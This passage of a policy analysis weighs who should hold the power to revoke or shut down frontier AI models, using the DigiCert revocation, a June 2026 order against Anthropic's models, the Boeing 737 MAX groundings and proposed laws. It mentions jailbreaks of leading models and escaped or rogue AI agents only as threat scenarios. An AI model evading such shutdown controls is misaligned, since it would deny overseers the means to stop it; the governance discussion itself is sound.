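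Alegeus argued that revocation would keep people out of their healthcare accounts and that a week's delay would do little harm. Both arguments were reasonable, but CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) points out that the court did not see all the contract documents. Industry rules require customers to agree that an issuer may revoke their certificates immediately. A judge with only hours to decide may not learn of that agreement unless the other side is there to mention it.

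The restraining order protected only Alegeus, but DigiCert extended the deadline for everyone to August 3. DigiCert said it did this after nearly 11 hours of talks with browser makers and customers about critical infrastructure, which took up much of the 24 hours. Google's Chrome team had told DigiCert that Chrome had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, so the decision was still left to DigiCert alone.

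DigiCert (2024) at first offered the extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances. So many applied that its staff could not review the requests, and it let nearly everyone wait. It revoked all 83,267 certificates by August 3 and resolved its dispute with Alegeus. It then found 1,308 email certificates with the same fault and revoked those by August 9. This later discovery is a good reason to treat confirmation as a separate step.

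DigiCert could have revoked the certificates within a day, but was delayed by customers who could not replace them in time. Many did not see the notice, some thought the email was a scam, and most had not automated replacement. A hospital without a tested backup for its AI model would have the same trouble if the model were revoked.

One participant in the public discussion of Rowley's report argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling anyone. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but it would also have cut people off from their healthcare accounts over a minor fault. DigiCert also had reason to avoid delay. A month earlier, Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, a rival issuer, partly because it revoked certificates slowly, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024).

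### Times for each holder

The table shows how long each holder might need, after receiving the evidence, to decide on a revocation and have someone carry it out.

| Holder | Deciding | Carrying out | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Up to 30 minutes after an alert (a target) | Up to 35 seconds, on research computers | OpenAI for the target; 凤凰网 for Control Room |
| Government agency | About a day in June 2026 | Under 5 hours in June 2026 | Herrera and Nolan; Anthropic |
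| Agency under the Kill Switch Act | No time limit | "As soon as practicable" | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Government-held key | About a day (estimate) | Seconds for a stop order, or up to 3 days with three-day chip licenses (estimates) | June 2026 case; Petrie's chip design |
| Court | About 7 hours for Alegeus; 17 and 30 days for temporary relief in Anthropic's Pentagon suits | Under 5 hours (estimate) | Rowley; court filing and ruling dates; June 2026 case |
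| Several key-holders | 11 hours or more (estimate) | Under 5 hours (estimate) | DigiCert's talks, in Rowley; June 2026 case |
| Nobody | No limit; hours of persuasion failed in June 2026 | Up to the developer | Axios |

Some of these figures come from a single case, and the court cases are imperfect matches because Alegeus wanted to delay a revocation and Anthropic wanted to lift a government label. A group of key-holders could take much less time than DigiCert's talks did if its members had signing devices at home and someone on duty at night, or much more if they had to travel to a secure site, as the internet's root-key volunteers do.

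Only the developer can act fast enough to stop an agent that is already attacking other computers, and even the developer needs automated help. For a technique that has not yet spread, an agency, a judge on call or a well-prepared group could act in time. For a slow biological danger, every holder in the table except "nobody" is probably fast enough, and the quality of the decision matters more than a day's difference in speed.

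### A short hold that lapses unless others confirm it

One compromise would let any one holder take a model offline for a short time. The model would come back automatically unless enough of the others confirmed the revocation. For example, any one of five holders could take a model offline for 24 hours, and three would have to agree to keep it offline longer.

A brief hold can be justified on weaker evidence than a long outage. Suppose a missed revocation would do four times as much harm as a wrongful outage of 18 days. The decision rule from the first section then justifies the long outage if the danger is more than 20 percent likely. If each day offline does equal harm, a one-day hold does 1/18 as much harm as the full outage. Suppose also that the danger is a rogue agent that would do half its damage on the first day. The hold would prevent twice as much harm as the full outage would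 cause, so the threshold for the hold is (1/18) / (1/18 + 2), or about 2.7 percent.

The first day probably costs more than the others because customers have to find a substitute in a hurry. But even if it cost five times the average, the threshold would be about 12 percent.

The same hold is a poor response to a slow danger. If the harm were spread evenly over two years, a one-day hold would prevent so little of it that the danger would have to be about 91 percent likely to justify the hold. The holders would usually do better to keep the model running, perhaps with one function disabled, while they tested it.

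Holds would also be common. At the invented error rates used earlier, at least one of five independent holders would wrongly impose a hold in 41 percent of false alarms. Three would wrongly confirm it in only 0.86 percent, so nearly all these mistaken holds would end within a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well customers can cope with a day's outage, and DigiCert's customers coped badly.

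At those error rates, three holders would also fail to confirm in 5.8 percent of cases where the danger is real, and the model would come back online. That could happen more often on a holiday weekend, when some of them might not answer. A duty roster would help, and so would letting two holders extend the hold once, for another day.

A day may also be too short to settle a technical dispute. Anthropic and the government needed 18 days in June to agree on a repair. DigiCert used up its five-day extension before it could work out which customers deserved an extension. The holders should therefore agree on exemptions for hospitals and other critical users before an emergency. They should use the hold to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to keep the model offline, not to design a permanent repair.

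Repeated holds are the most serious weakness. If five holders each imposed a seven-day hold in turn, the model would be offline for 35 days without any confirmation, nearly twice as long as the June outage. The rules could forbid a second hold based on the same finding, but someone who wanted to keep a model offline could look for another jailbreak. If AISI can find a universal jailbreak for a leading model in six hours, a determined agency could probably find a minor one every week.

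A limit on total time would be harder to evade. The holders might share an allowance of 48 hours of unconfirmed holds in any 90 days. Once they had used it up, any new hold would need two signatures. A careless or hostile holder could still waste the allowance on a trivial alarm, leaving the others to find a second signature in a real emergency. If that were hard to do at night, the developer's own power to pause the model would matter most.

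## Who could misuse or block the power

Someone who wastes a group's emergency holds on trivial alarms may be careless, or may want the model offline for reasons unrelated to safety. Capture, the second test for comparing holders, can lead to wrongful revocations or missed ones, and a safeguard against one can make the other more likely. A captured holder might revoke a capability to hurt a rival or punish a critic, or refuse to revoke it to protect a friend or an income.

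| Holder | Who might steer it, and how | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Managers and investors, by not looking for dangers that would cost revenue | Outside access to logs; protected reports from staff |
| Government agency | Politicians who dislike a company; rivals who pass on selective evidence; developers who offer officials jobs | Written findings; the same tests on rival models; records of meetings |
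| Government-held key | The same people, who could also let a license lapse without giving an order | A log of every signature and refusal |
| Court | Whichever side controls the evidence | Disclosure to the other side; written reasons |
| Several key-holders | Whoever appoints most of them, or a bloc with a shared interest | Each holder's vote and reasons |
| Nobody | Anyone who can reach a minister or a chief executive | Often nothing, since nobody has to keep a record |

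Revoking a capability to punish a company is easier to notice than protecting a company by doing nothing, because a revocation leaves a written order and an angry company, while a decision not to act may leave no trace until someone gets hurt.

### What research on regulators has found

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. A favorable rule is worth a great deal to each of a few companies, so they lobby for it. Its cost falls on millions of people, none of whom loses enough to organize against it. In the 1930s, for example, American states tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where railroads had more to fear from their competition.

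The theory fits AI fairly well. A handful of developers would lose a lot from a revocation, while most of the people a dangerous model might harm don't know they are the ones at risk. But the theory explains less about politicians who use a power against a company they dislike.

Later studies give mixed results. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining many American banks. The federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often. The study linked the states' leniency to concern for local economies and found no support for the idea that officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. A regulator can therefore be too soft on an industry without anyone being corrupt.

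Evidence on the "revolving door" between agencies and industry is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that future job prospects generally made lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission tougher, presumably because winning hard cases impresses employers. The lawyers in Washington were a partial exception. An official's career is a reason to examine their decisions closely, but it doesn't prove bias.

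### Whether the June order was retaliation

The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos looked to many people like a punishment. Rasser recalls that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. In August, a district judge found that the Pentagon's earlier blacklisting of the company was retaliation, though an appeals court disagreed in a parallel case.

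Unequal treatment is better evidence than insults because it shows what officials did. Rozenshtein noted three days after the order that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, asks whether a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar order. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which is a more serious kind than Amazon's, but Washington issued no similar order against that model. The comparison is imperfect because a developer may fix such a flaw before officials have to decide anything.

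Amazon had conflicting interests. It builds its own models, and Rasser describes its report as coming from a competitor. But it was also one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Anthropic had just raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed to list its shares, according to Herrera and Nolan. A worldwide shutdown put Amazon's investment at risk.

The innocent explanation is also plausible. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with officials during a call about something else. This account comes from sources familiar with Amazon, who have reason to make the company look good, but other reports are consistent with it. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that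 week. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already following Mythos because big banks planned to use it, which made him a natural person to tell.

Anthropic itself had repeatedly warned that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. An official who believed those warnings could have been honestly alarmed to hear that the safeguards had failed. The unequal treatment could also have been innocent, since officials saw no comparable threat in other companies' models at the time and soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

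A plot by Amazon is the least likely of these explanations. Official hostility may well have mattered, even if nobody sought revenge, because people who distrust a company are less likely to believe it when it calls a finding trivial.

The public record is not enough to determine how much it mattered. The Commerce Department has not officially published its letter, and the National Security Agency's check of Amazon's findings remains secret. It is also unclear whether officials tried the technique on any other model before acting. If they did and the technique failed, the claim of retaliation would be much weaker. If they never tried it, either hostility or haste could explain why.

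### The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a case of the opposite failure. Its new software, MCAS, could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

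The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames Boeing's design and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration. It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture.

Much of the evidence concerns delegation. The FAA let certain Boeing employees check on its behalf that designs met its rules. In 2016, one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, but did not tell the agency. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents said the FAA delegated too much to industry, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as a reason people don't report safety problems.

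After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had to decide whether to ground the fleet. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a repair to MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA expected the repair by July 2019 and let the planes keep flying, with a reminder to pilots about how to respond if MCAS malfunctioned.

The forecast was based on 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, and it implies one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. If about 350 aircraft flew for the seven months until the repair, the chance of another crash was about 2 percent. An honest official might have accepted that risk, even though it is high when a crash could kill everyone on board.

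The more serious problem was the forecast's assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing had not told the FAA. A company that controls what a regulator knows doesn't need to influence the regulator's loyalties, and an AI agency that relies on a developer's own test results would have the same weakness.

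The career of the FAA's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, also attracted suspicion. He had spent four years at a trade group that represents Boeing and returned to the agency after it certified the MAX. He told investigators he recalled no conversation with Boeing about the aircraft between the two crashes. Emails show that a Boeing vice president arranged a call with him about Lion Air in January 2019. The committee could not establish whether the call took place, and none of this evidence shows that he protected Boeing.

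In a separate, less damning inquiry, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in it led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, according to HSToday. Both accounts can be true, because officials can faithfully follow a process that leaves too much of the work to the company.

### Many regulators, one aircraft

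China and Indonesia grounded the MAX on March 11, the day after the second crash. The FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify action. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union grounded the aircraft on March 12, but the FAA announced that evening that it still saw "no basis" to ground it. Meanwhile, Boeing's chief executive had assured President Trump by phone that the plane was safe.

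Some of the FAA's own engineers recommended grounding the Boeing 737 MAX because the two crashes looked similar, but senior officials chose to wait for more detailed data, Wallace reported for CNN, citing a later inspector general's report. Some data did suggest the crashes were unrelated. Sawt Beirut's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, a Reuters story, adds that one engineer's draft analysis on March 12 put the fleet's risk at over 13 times the agency's guideline.

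Canada grounded the plane on March 13, and the FAA followed that afternoon. Even when it changed its mind, the FAA depended on Boeing for the evidence that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the crash site was in a position that allowed MCAS to activate.

Each regulator could ground the MAX in its own territory, so the FAA's delay could not keep the aircraft flying everywhere. By the time the FAA acted, most of the world's passengers no longer depended on its judgment. A mistaken grounding would also have done limited harm, because it would mainly have affected flights in one country. China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, so people could suspect it of wanting to hurt Boeing. A suspicious motive is a reason to check the evidence rather than dismiss it, and China's order was right.

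The regulators did not judge fully independently. The European agency cited its lack of direct access to the investigation as one reason for caution, and some countries may have followed others. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as it is when key-holders copy one another.

Territorial powers would work less well for AI than for aircraft. An aircraft banned from European airspace can't crash in Europe. Withdrawing a model in Europe could protect users there from its bad medical advice, for example, but someone in Texas could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. Only a holder with power over the developer or the servers can stop a hosted model everywhere. That holder will often be the developer's home government, which has the most to gain from the company's success.

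The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. Its administrator said it had grounded the aircraft "within hours". But nine months later, the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective. A regulator can become more willing to use its power to revoke without getting better at finding problems before an accident.

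### Whether having no agency is itself capture

Critics of a new AI agency often cite cases of regulatory capture like Boeing's. Rasser replies that the United States already has a captured system. In June, a private company's unvalidated claim reached a cabinet secretary, officials judged it behind closed doors, and nobody had to publish a finding. Rasser argues that any risk of capture in a statutory agency is "strictly less" than in a system where the outcome depends on which chief executive can call which secretary.

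This is a good answer to the claim that having no agency keeps politics out, but "strictly less" goes too far. The FAA had a statute, experts and published rules, and its approval reassured airlines and passengers about an unsafe aircraft. An AI agency could give the same false reassurance about a dangerous model. A standing agency could also misuse its power repeatedly, while improvised orders are likely to be rarer.

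Rasser's argument is more convincing as a case for keeping records. Investigators could reconstruct the FAA's mistakes because the agency had written analyses and Congress could demand them. Rasser would require the AI agency to publish unclassified findings and undergo audits by the Government Accountability Office, and the agency would expire unless Congress renewed it. These measures would make capture easier to discover, although perhaps only after it had done damage.

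Rasser would fund the agency from taxes rather than industry fees. Fees tie an agency's income to the companies it regulates, as in the proposed California commission, but tax funding lets legislators cut the budget of an agency whose decisions their donors dislike. A fixed levy that neither the companies nor the agency could change each year might be better than either fees or taxes.

### Published triggers

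Setting out in advance what justifies a revocation lets outsiders check whether an order meets the standard and notice when officials fail to act. Outsiders can't do either with the White House's framework for reviewing models before release, because only the participating companies know its details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The June executive order also lets "trusted partners" receive models early, but the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that this status has no established criteria. Officials could therefore favor a friendly company without breaking any rule.

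Triggers for revoking a capability are hard to define well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that "reportable cyber incident" still has no settled definition, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them. Developers may also respond to a precise trigger by staying just short of it, which would not guarantee safety, since Boeing aircraft that complied with the rules still crashed.

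A numerical limit also doesn't guarantee action. The FAA had a risk guideline and waited even though a draft analysis put the risk far above it. A trigger would work better if, whenever a test result exceeded the published limit, the holder had to restrict the capability within a day or sign a statement explaining why not. The holder could still decline to make a revocation it thought was mistaken, but someone would have to defend the decision to do nothing.

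### Conflict-of-interest rules

An agency shouldn't ignore a warning just because it comes from the developer's rival, who may know more than anyone else about a model's flaws. The agency could require the rival to disclose any investment, contract or competing product, and then have its own staff reproduce the finding before ordering a long outage.

Rasser proposes "cooling-off" periods, during which former officials may not work for the companies they regulated. That makes sense for the few people who decide on revocations, but applying it to every technical employee would drive away specialists the agency badly needs. The evidence on revolving doors is too mixed to justify losing them.

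Payment may matter more than careers. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private auditors would check developers. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. But developers would pay the auditors, and Sexton warns that badly designed audits could become rubber stamps. Assigning auditors to companies, as California's report suggests, would help more if a common fund paid the auditors.

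### Fixed terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Rasser's plan also relies on fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, so that no president could replace them all at once. The case for some protection is strong, because the Commerce Secretary can dismiss at will the director of CAISI, the department's testing center, which Rasser would build on.

However, American law now makes such terms much weaker. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent and probably reaches other commissions that enforce the law against private parties. Ordering a company to withdraw a model would almost certainly count as such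 enforcement. The Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day, but it relied on the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency couldn't claim.

A fixed term probably wouldn't prevent the president from removing an official before it ends. Congress can still require Senate confirmation for officials, and a quorum or supermajority for decisions. Suppose a commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to revoke. A president who wanted to punish a company would need at least one vote from outside the president's party, and replacing a member who refused would require the Senate's consent.

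The same rule makes it easier for the president to protect a friend. The president could fire two members and leave their seats empty, and the remaining three could not revoke anything. Congress could lower the number of votes needed when seats are vacant, but that would weaken the protection against punitive orders. A court, or a group that includes holders outside the executive branch, is therefore a better safeguard than a commission whose members the president can fire.

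### Equal treatment of similar models

An equal-treatment rule would require the holder to run the same test on comparable models and either treat them alike or explain why not. In June, the rule would have addressed the main reason to suspect retaliation, and a government laboratory could have done the tests within days.

The rule would improve safety as well as fairness. As Adam Gleave, who runs the research firm FAR.AI, told Axios, "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market."

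Officials could still argue over which models are similar. They might also respond to an unfair order by extending it to everyone, turning one wrongful revocation into several. An order in a real emergency shouldn't have to wait for tests of other models, so it would make sense to allow perhaps a week afterward for the comparison and to publish the results.

### Compensation for wrongful revocation

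If the government had to pay for wrongful shutdowns, officials would have a reason to count losses they can now ignore. Under current law, it usually doesn't have to. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), for example, the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to destroy diseased cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards, without paying them for the trees.

Compensation should depend on whether the evidence justified the order at the time, not on whether the danger turned out to be real. If a disaster would be bad enough to justify acting on a 1 percent chance of it, about 99 out of 100 such orders will look unnecessary afterward.

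The money also shouldn't come from the agency's own budget. An 18-day outage of a model that earns $20 million a day would cost $360 million in lost revenue alone. Sexton proposes a budget of at least $100 million a year for CAISI, so paying for a single mistake could use up the agency's whole budget, and its officials would be afraid to act.

Even if the Treasury compensated companies for wrongful revocations, that would not address capture that keeps officials from acting. People harmed because officials failed to revoke a capability can rarely sue the government. In United States v. Varig Airlines (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal law protected the FAA's certification decisions from negligence claims. If companies could recover their losses from a wrongful order but victims of inaction could recover nothing, a cautious official would find it safer to leave a dangerous model running.

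## What makes a revocation legitimate, and who may lift it

The third test for comparing holders is legitimacy, meaning whether a holder has the right to decide for everybody else. A holder can be fast and free of capture and still lack that right. When the Commerce Department's order took Fable offline in June, Americans could at least complain to officials they had elected, but patients at a British hospital that used the model could not.

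### Authorization, procedure, competence and acceptance

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, the quality of the process in between. David Beetham, in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), also looked for actions that express consent, such as voting or signing an agreement. Applied to revocation, these ideas suggest four sources of legitimacy:

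- authorization: elected lawmakers gave the holder the power
- fair procedure: the holder follows known rules, gives reasons and hears objections
- competence: the holder can recognize a real danger and choose a measure that stops it
- acceptance: the people who bear the consequences go along with the decision

Acceptance of a revocation is weak evidence by itself that the revocation is legitimate, because people may not know how poor the evidence for the shutdown was. But whoever holds the authority to revoke can't ignore acceptance, since customers who reject the arrangement may move to open-weight models.

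| Holder | Authorization | Fair procedure | Competence | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None from voters | Its own rules, which it can change | Strong on its own model | Customers agree by contract; people at risk never do |
| Government agency | Strong under a specific statute | Depends on the statute; poor in June | Uneven | Weak abroad and among people who distrust the government |
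| Government-held key | Needs the same statute | Weak, since the model can stop before anyone objects | Poor at narrow measures if it controls whole chips | Weaker still abroad |
| Court | Strong if a statute defines the danger | Strong | Weak on disputed technical evidence | Probably broad at home |
| Several key-holders | Weak for private members unless a statute names them | Good if each gives reasons | Potentially the strongest | Broad if users and people at risk have a key |
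| Nobody | Lawmakers' choice, if they actually considered it | None | Left to developers | Good among customers, poor among people at risk |

No holder does well in every column. The usual remedy is for lawmakers to define the power and specialists to apply it. OpenAI agrees that lawmakers should define it. Its June blueprint for a federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology analyzed line by line, would leave the rules to democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone". The institute adds that lawmakers must be able to develop their own policies, because merely ratifying companies' proposals would not satisfy that principle.

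Specialists also need the means to do the job. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) says that anyone who orders a shutdown has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Popularity doesn't give a president this knowledge.

Clear legal authority may also be useless in practice. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system fast enough. Cutting it might not stop the system anyway, since data centers in two recent events kept running on on-site backup power after losing their grid connection. The researchers also object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Their criticism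 is fair, since voters who authorize a shutdown power presumably expect it to work.

### What Americans have told pollsters

Recent polls show strong support for controlling AI, but they are a poor guide to who should control it, because people can want the government to act and still distrust the politicians who would do it. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about eight in ten US adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. However, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

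Companies probably wouldn't win such a contest either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. "Independent" could mean independent of the companies, the government or both, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer an agency, a court or a private evaluator. A Politico poll that Frazier and Klaassen cite measured fear rather than trust. Six in ten adults in that poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted a pause in development.

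These answers fit an independent or shared holder better than a company or a cabinet secretary acting alone, but that is only an inference because respondents were not asked to choose. Pollsters would learn more by describing a case, such as a popular model that might help criminals attack hospitals, and asking who should decide whether to turn it off.

### Users abroad

Under one democratic principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, this principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. For a hosted model, it covers the people who lose the model and the people it might harm. Many of these people live outside the country that can withdraw the model.

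According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted after the June outage that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it went offline. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, reports that the order angered Europeans. In Rostoum's view, allied governments learned from it that Washington can use access to AI as leverage in foreign policy, with immediate effect, and that they have no real recourse.

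Despite the anger, those governments had no say. Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the dispute through private letters, and the partial return of Mythos in June excluded foreign organizations, no matter how badly they needed the model.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the British government rejected calls for its own kill switch. The argument in the headline is that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. Whether or not that justifies doing nothing about the danger, a British switch wouldn't have helped with the outage, because it could have stopped Fable in Britain but not restored it. The European Commission is in the same position, since the AI Act lets it restrict or withdraw a model but not compel an American company to supply one. Britain and the Commission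 can each add a revocation of their own but can't lift Washington's.

An American revocation can also benefit foreigners. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, European hospitals would have been likely targets, and the order would have protected them too. But foreigners had no way to argue for or against the order.

Washington could give allied governments a say without giving up the final decision. A law could require whoever holds the revocation authority to consult them before extending an outage beyond a few days, and let them nominate critical users for any exemption. This would slow the decision to extend an outage but not the initial order.

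### An international holder

A more ambitious answer is to give the power to an international body. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Forethought described a nine-country project, and Aarne and Petrie proposed that states jointly approve the rules on AI chips. Both plans go further than the OpenAI suggestion because they would give governments technical means of stopping a model.

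The IAEA is a limited precedent for an agency that revokes AI capabilities, because its inspectors can discover a violation but can't close a reactor. The agency's board reports the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response. If an AI agency worked the same way, the United States and China could each veto action against their own companies.

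At a minimum, the United States and China would have to agree, because American developers make the strongest hosted models and Chinese developers make the best open-weight ones. A plan that relied on chip licenses would also need agreement from the places that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

The United States would have to give up final authority over its own companies and show foreign officials evidence of weaknesses in those companies' models. It would also have to decide whether the body could stop models that its military uses. China would have to let outsiders delay or forbid the publication of model weights, since revocation comes too late once the weights are public. Neither government seems close to accepting these terms. Trump has opposed even slowing AI development because he is concerned that China would gain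 an advantage.

A similar proposal failed in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons once an international authority controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. An AI treaty could also stall, with each side waiting for the other to surrender control.

The European Union is a more encouraging example, since its 27 member states already let the Commission request a model's withdrawal from their whole market. But these states share a parliament and a court that can overrule the Commission, and they gave up control of a market while keeping control of their own armies' software. The United States and China share no such institutions. For now, an agreement among allies on notice and exemptions is more realistic than giving an international body the authority to revoke.

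### California and the federal government

Within the United States, two elected governments claim authority over the same companies. Governor Gavin Newsom's September 18 order revived a kill switch idea he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The experts' work led to the state's November plan.

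Newsom cited federal neglect as part of his justification for acting. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) accuses Trump of "ignoring his responsibility to protect Americans". Cirrone (2026) reported in *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* that Newsom also called for stricter federal regulation.

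The administration had been trying to limit state AI laws since the previous winter. Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, made overriding them a federal priority and told agencies to review them, according to AI Law Wiki's *Rep. Beyer Introduces GUARDRAILS Act to Repeal Trump AI Moratorium* (2026). Newsom criticized the order the same day in a statement, Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). A bill from Representative Don Beyer would cancel the order and bar spending on it. The bill contains no AI rules to replace the order, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8031*.

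An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would block new state obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

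Shutdown orders are not on the list. If the bill passed, California might keep the power to stop a model but lose the audits and 48-hour incident reports that its plan relies on to decide when to use that power. Its attorney general could opt in to receive the federal auditors' reports, but the state could not require its own tests. In its analysis of OpenAI's similar plan, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that overriding state laws before the federal system works would leave a period with neither in effect.

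A state has a reasonable basis for authority over its own market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were outside the state. The ruling supports banning the sale of a dangerous model to Californians, but gives much less support to ordering a San Francisco company to stop serving customers in Ohio.

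Letting either of two governments revoke also means more wrongful revocations but fewer missed dangers. At the invented error rates used for key-holders, at least one of two independent governments would revoke in 19 percent of false alarms, compared with 10 percent for a single government, but both would miss only 4 percent of real dangers, compared with 20 percent. If all fifty states and the federal government could each stop a model nationwide, at least one would almost certainly do so in any false alarm. Confining a state's order to its own territory keeps the benefit of a second opinion and limits the damage from a mistake. This is also practical because a company can check a user's location more easily than their nationality.

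### When an order ends

Most of the debate about shutdown powers concerns who can turn a model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, another U.S. House of Representatives bill, has no clause on when an order ends or who must lift it. The deadlines for appealing an order are short and run from the day of the order. A company that repaired its model three months later would therefore have no formal way under the bill to ask for the order to end, and would depend on the goodwill of the Secretary of Homeland Security.

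The FRONTIER Act is much better on this point. It gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce and sets a time limit on each order.

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
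2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on a full written finding.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

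Each order must also state the conditions that would end it. The Secretary must lift it, in whole or in part, once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. In June, Anthropic had no written conditions to meet, and Sexton complains that the administration never explained why it lifted the controls.

The procedure has serious gaps during the first 45 days. Courts can hear constitutional challenges to the law itself in that time, but they cannot review a provisional order. The Secretary must send the order to congressional committees within three days but need not publish it. An outage as long as June's could therefore begin and end without a judge's review or a public explanation. Requiring the Secretary to publish a short, redacted version of every provisional order would help.

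The bill also forbids any federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage a repeat of the June letter but might not prevent it. Officials could argue that the letter's concern about foreign military-intelligence users is a different ground, so the deadlines don't apply.

### Orders that expire and orders that last until lifted

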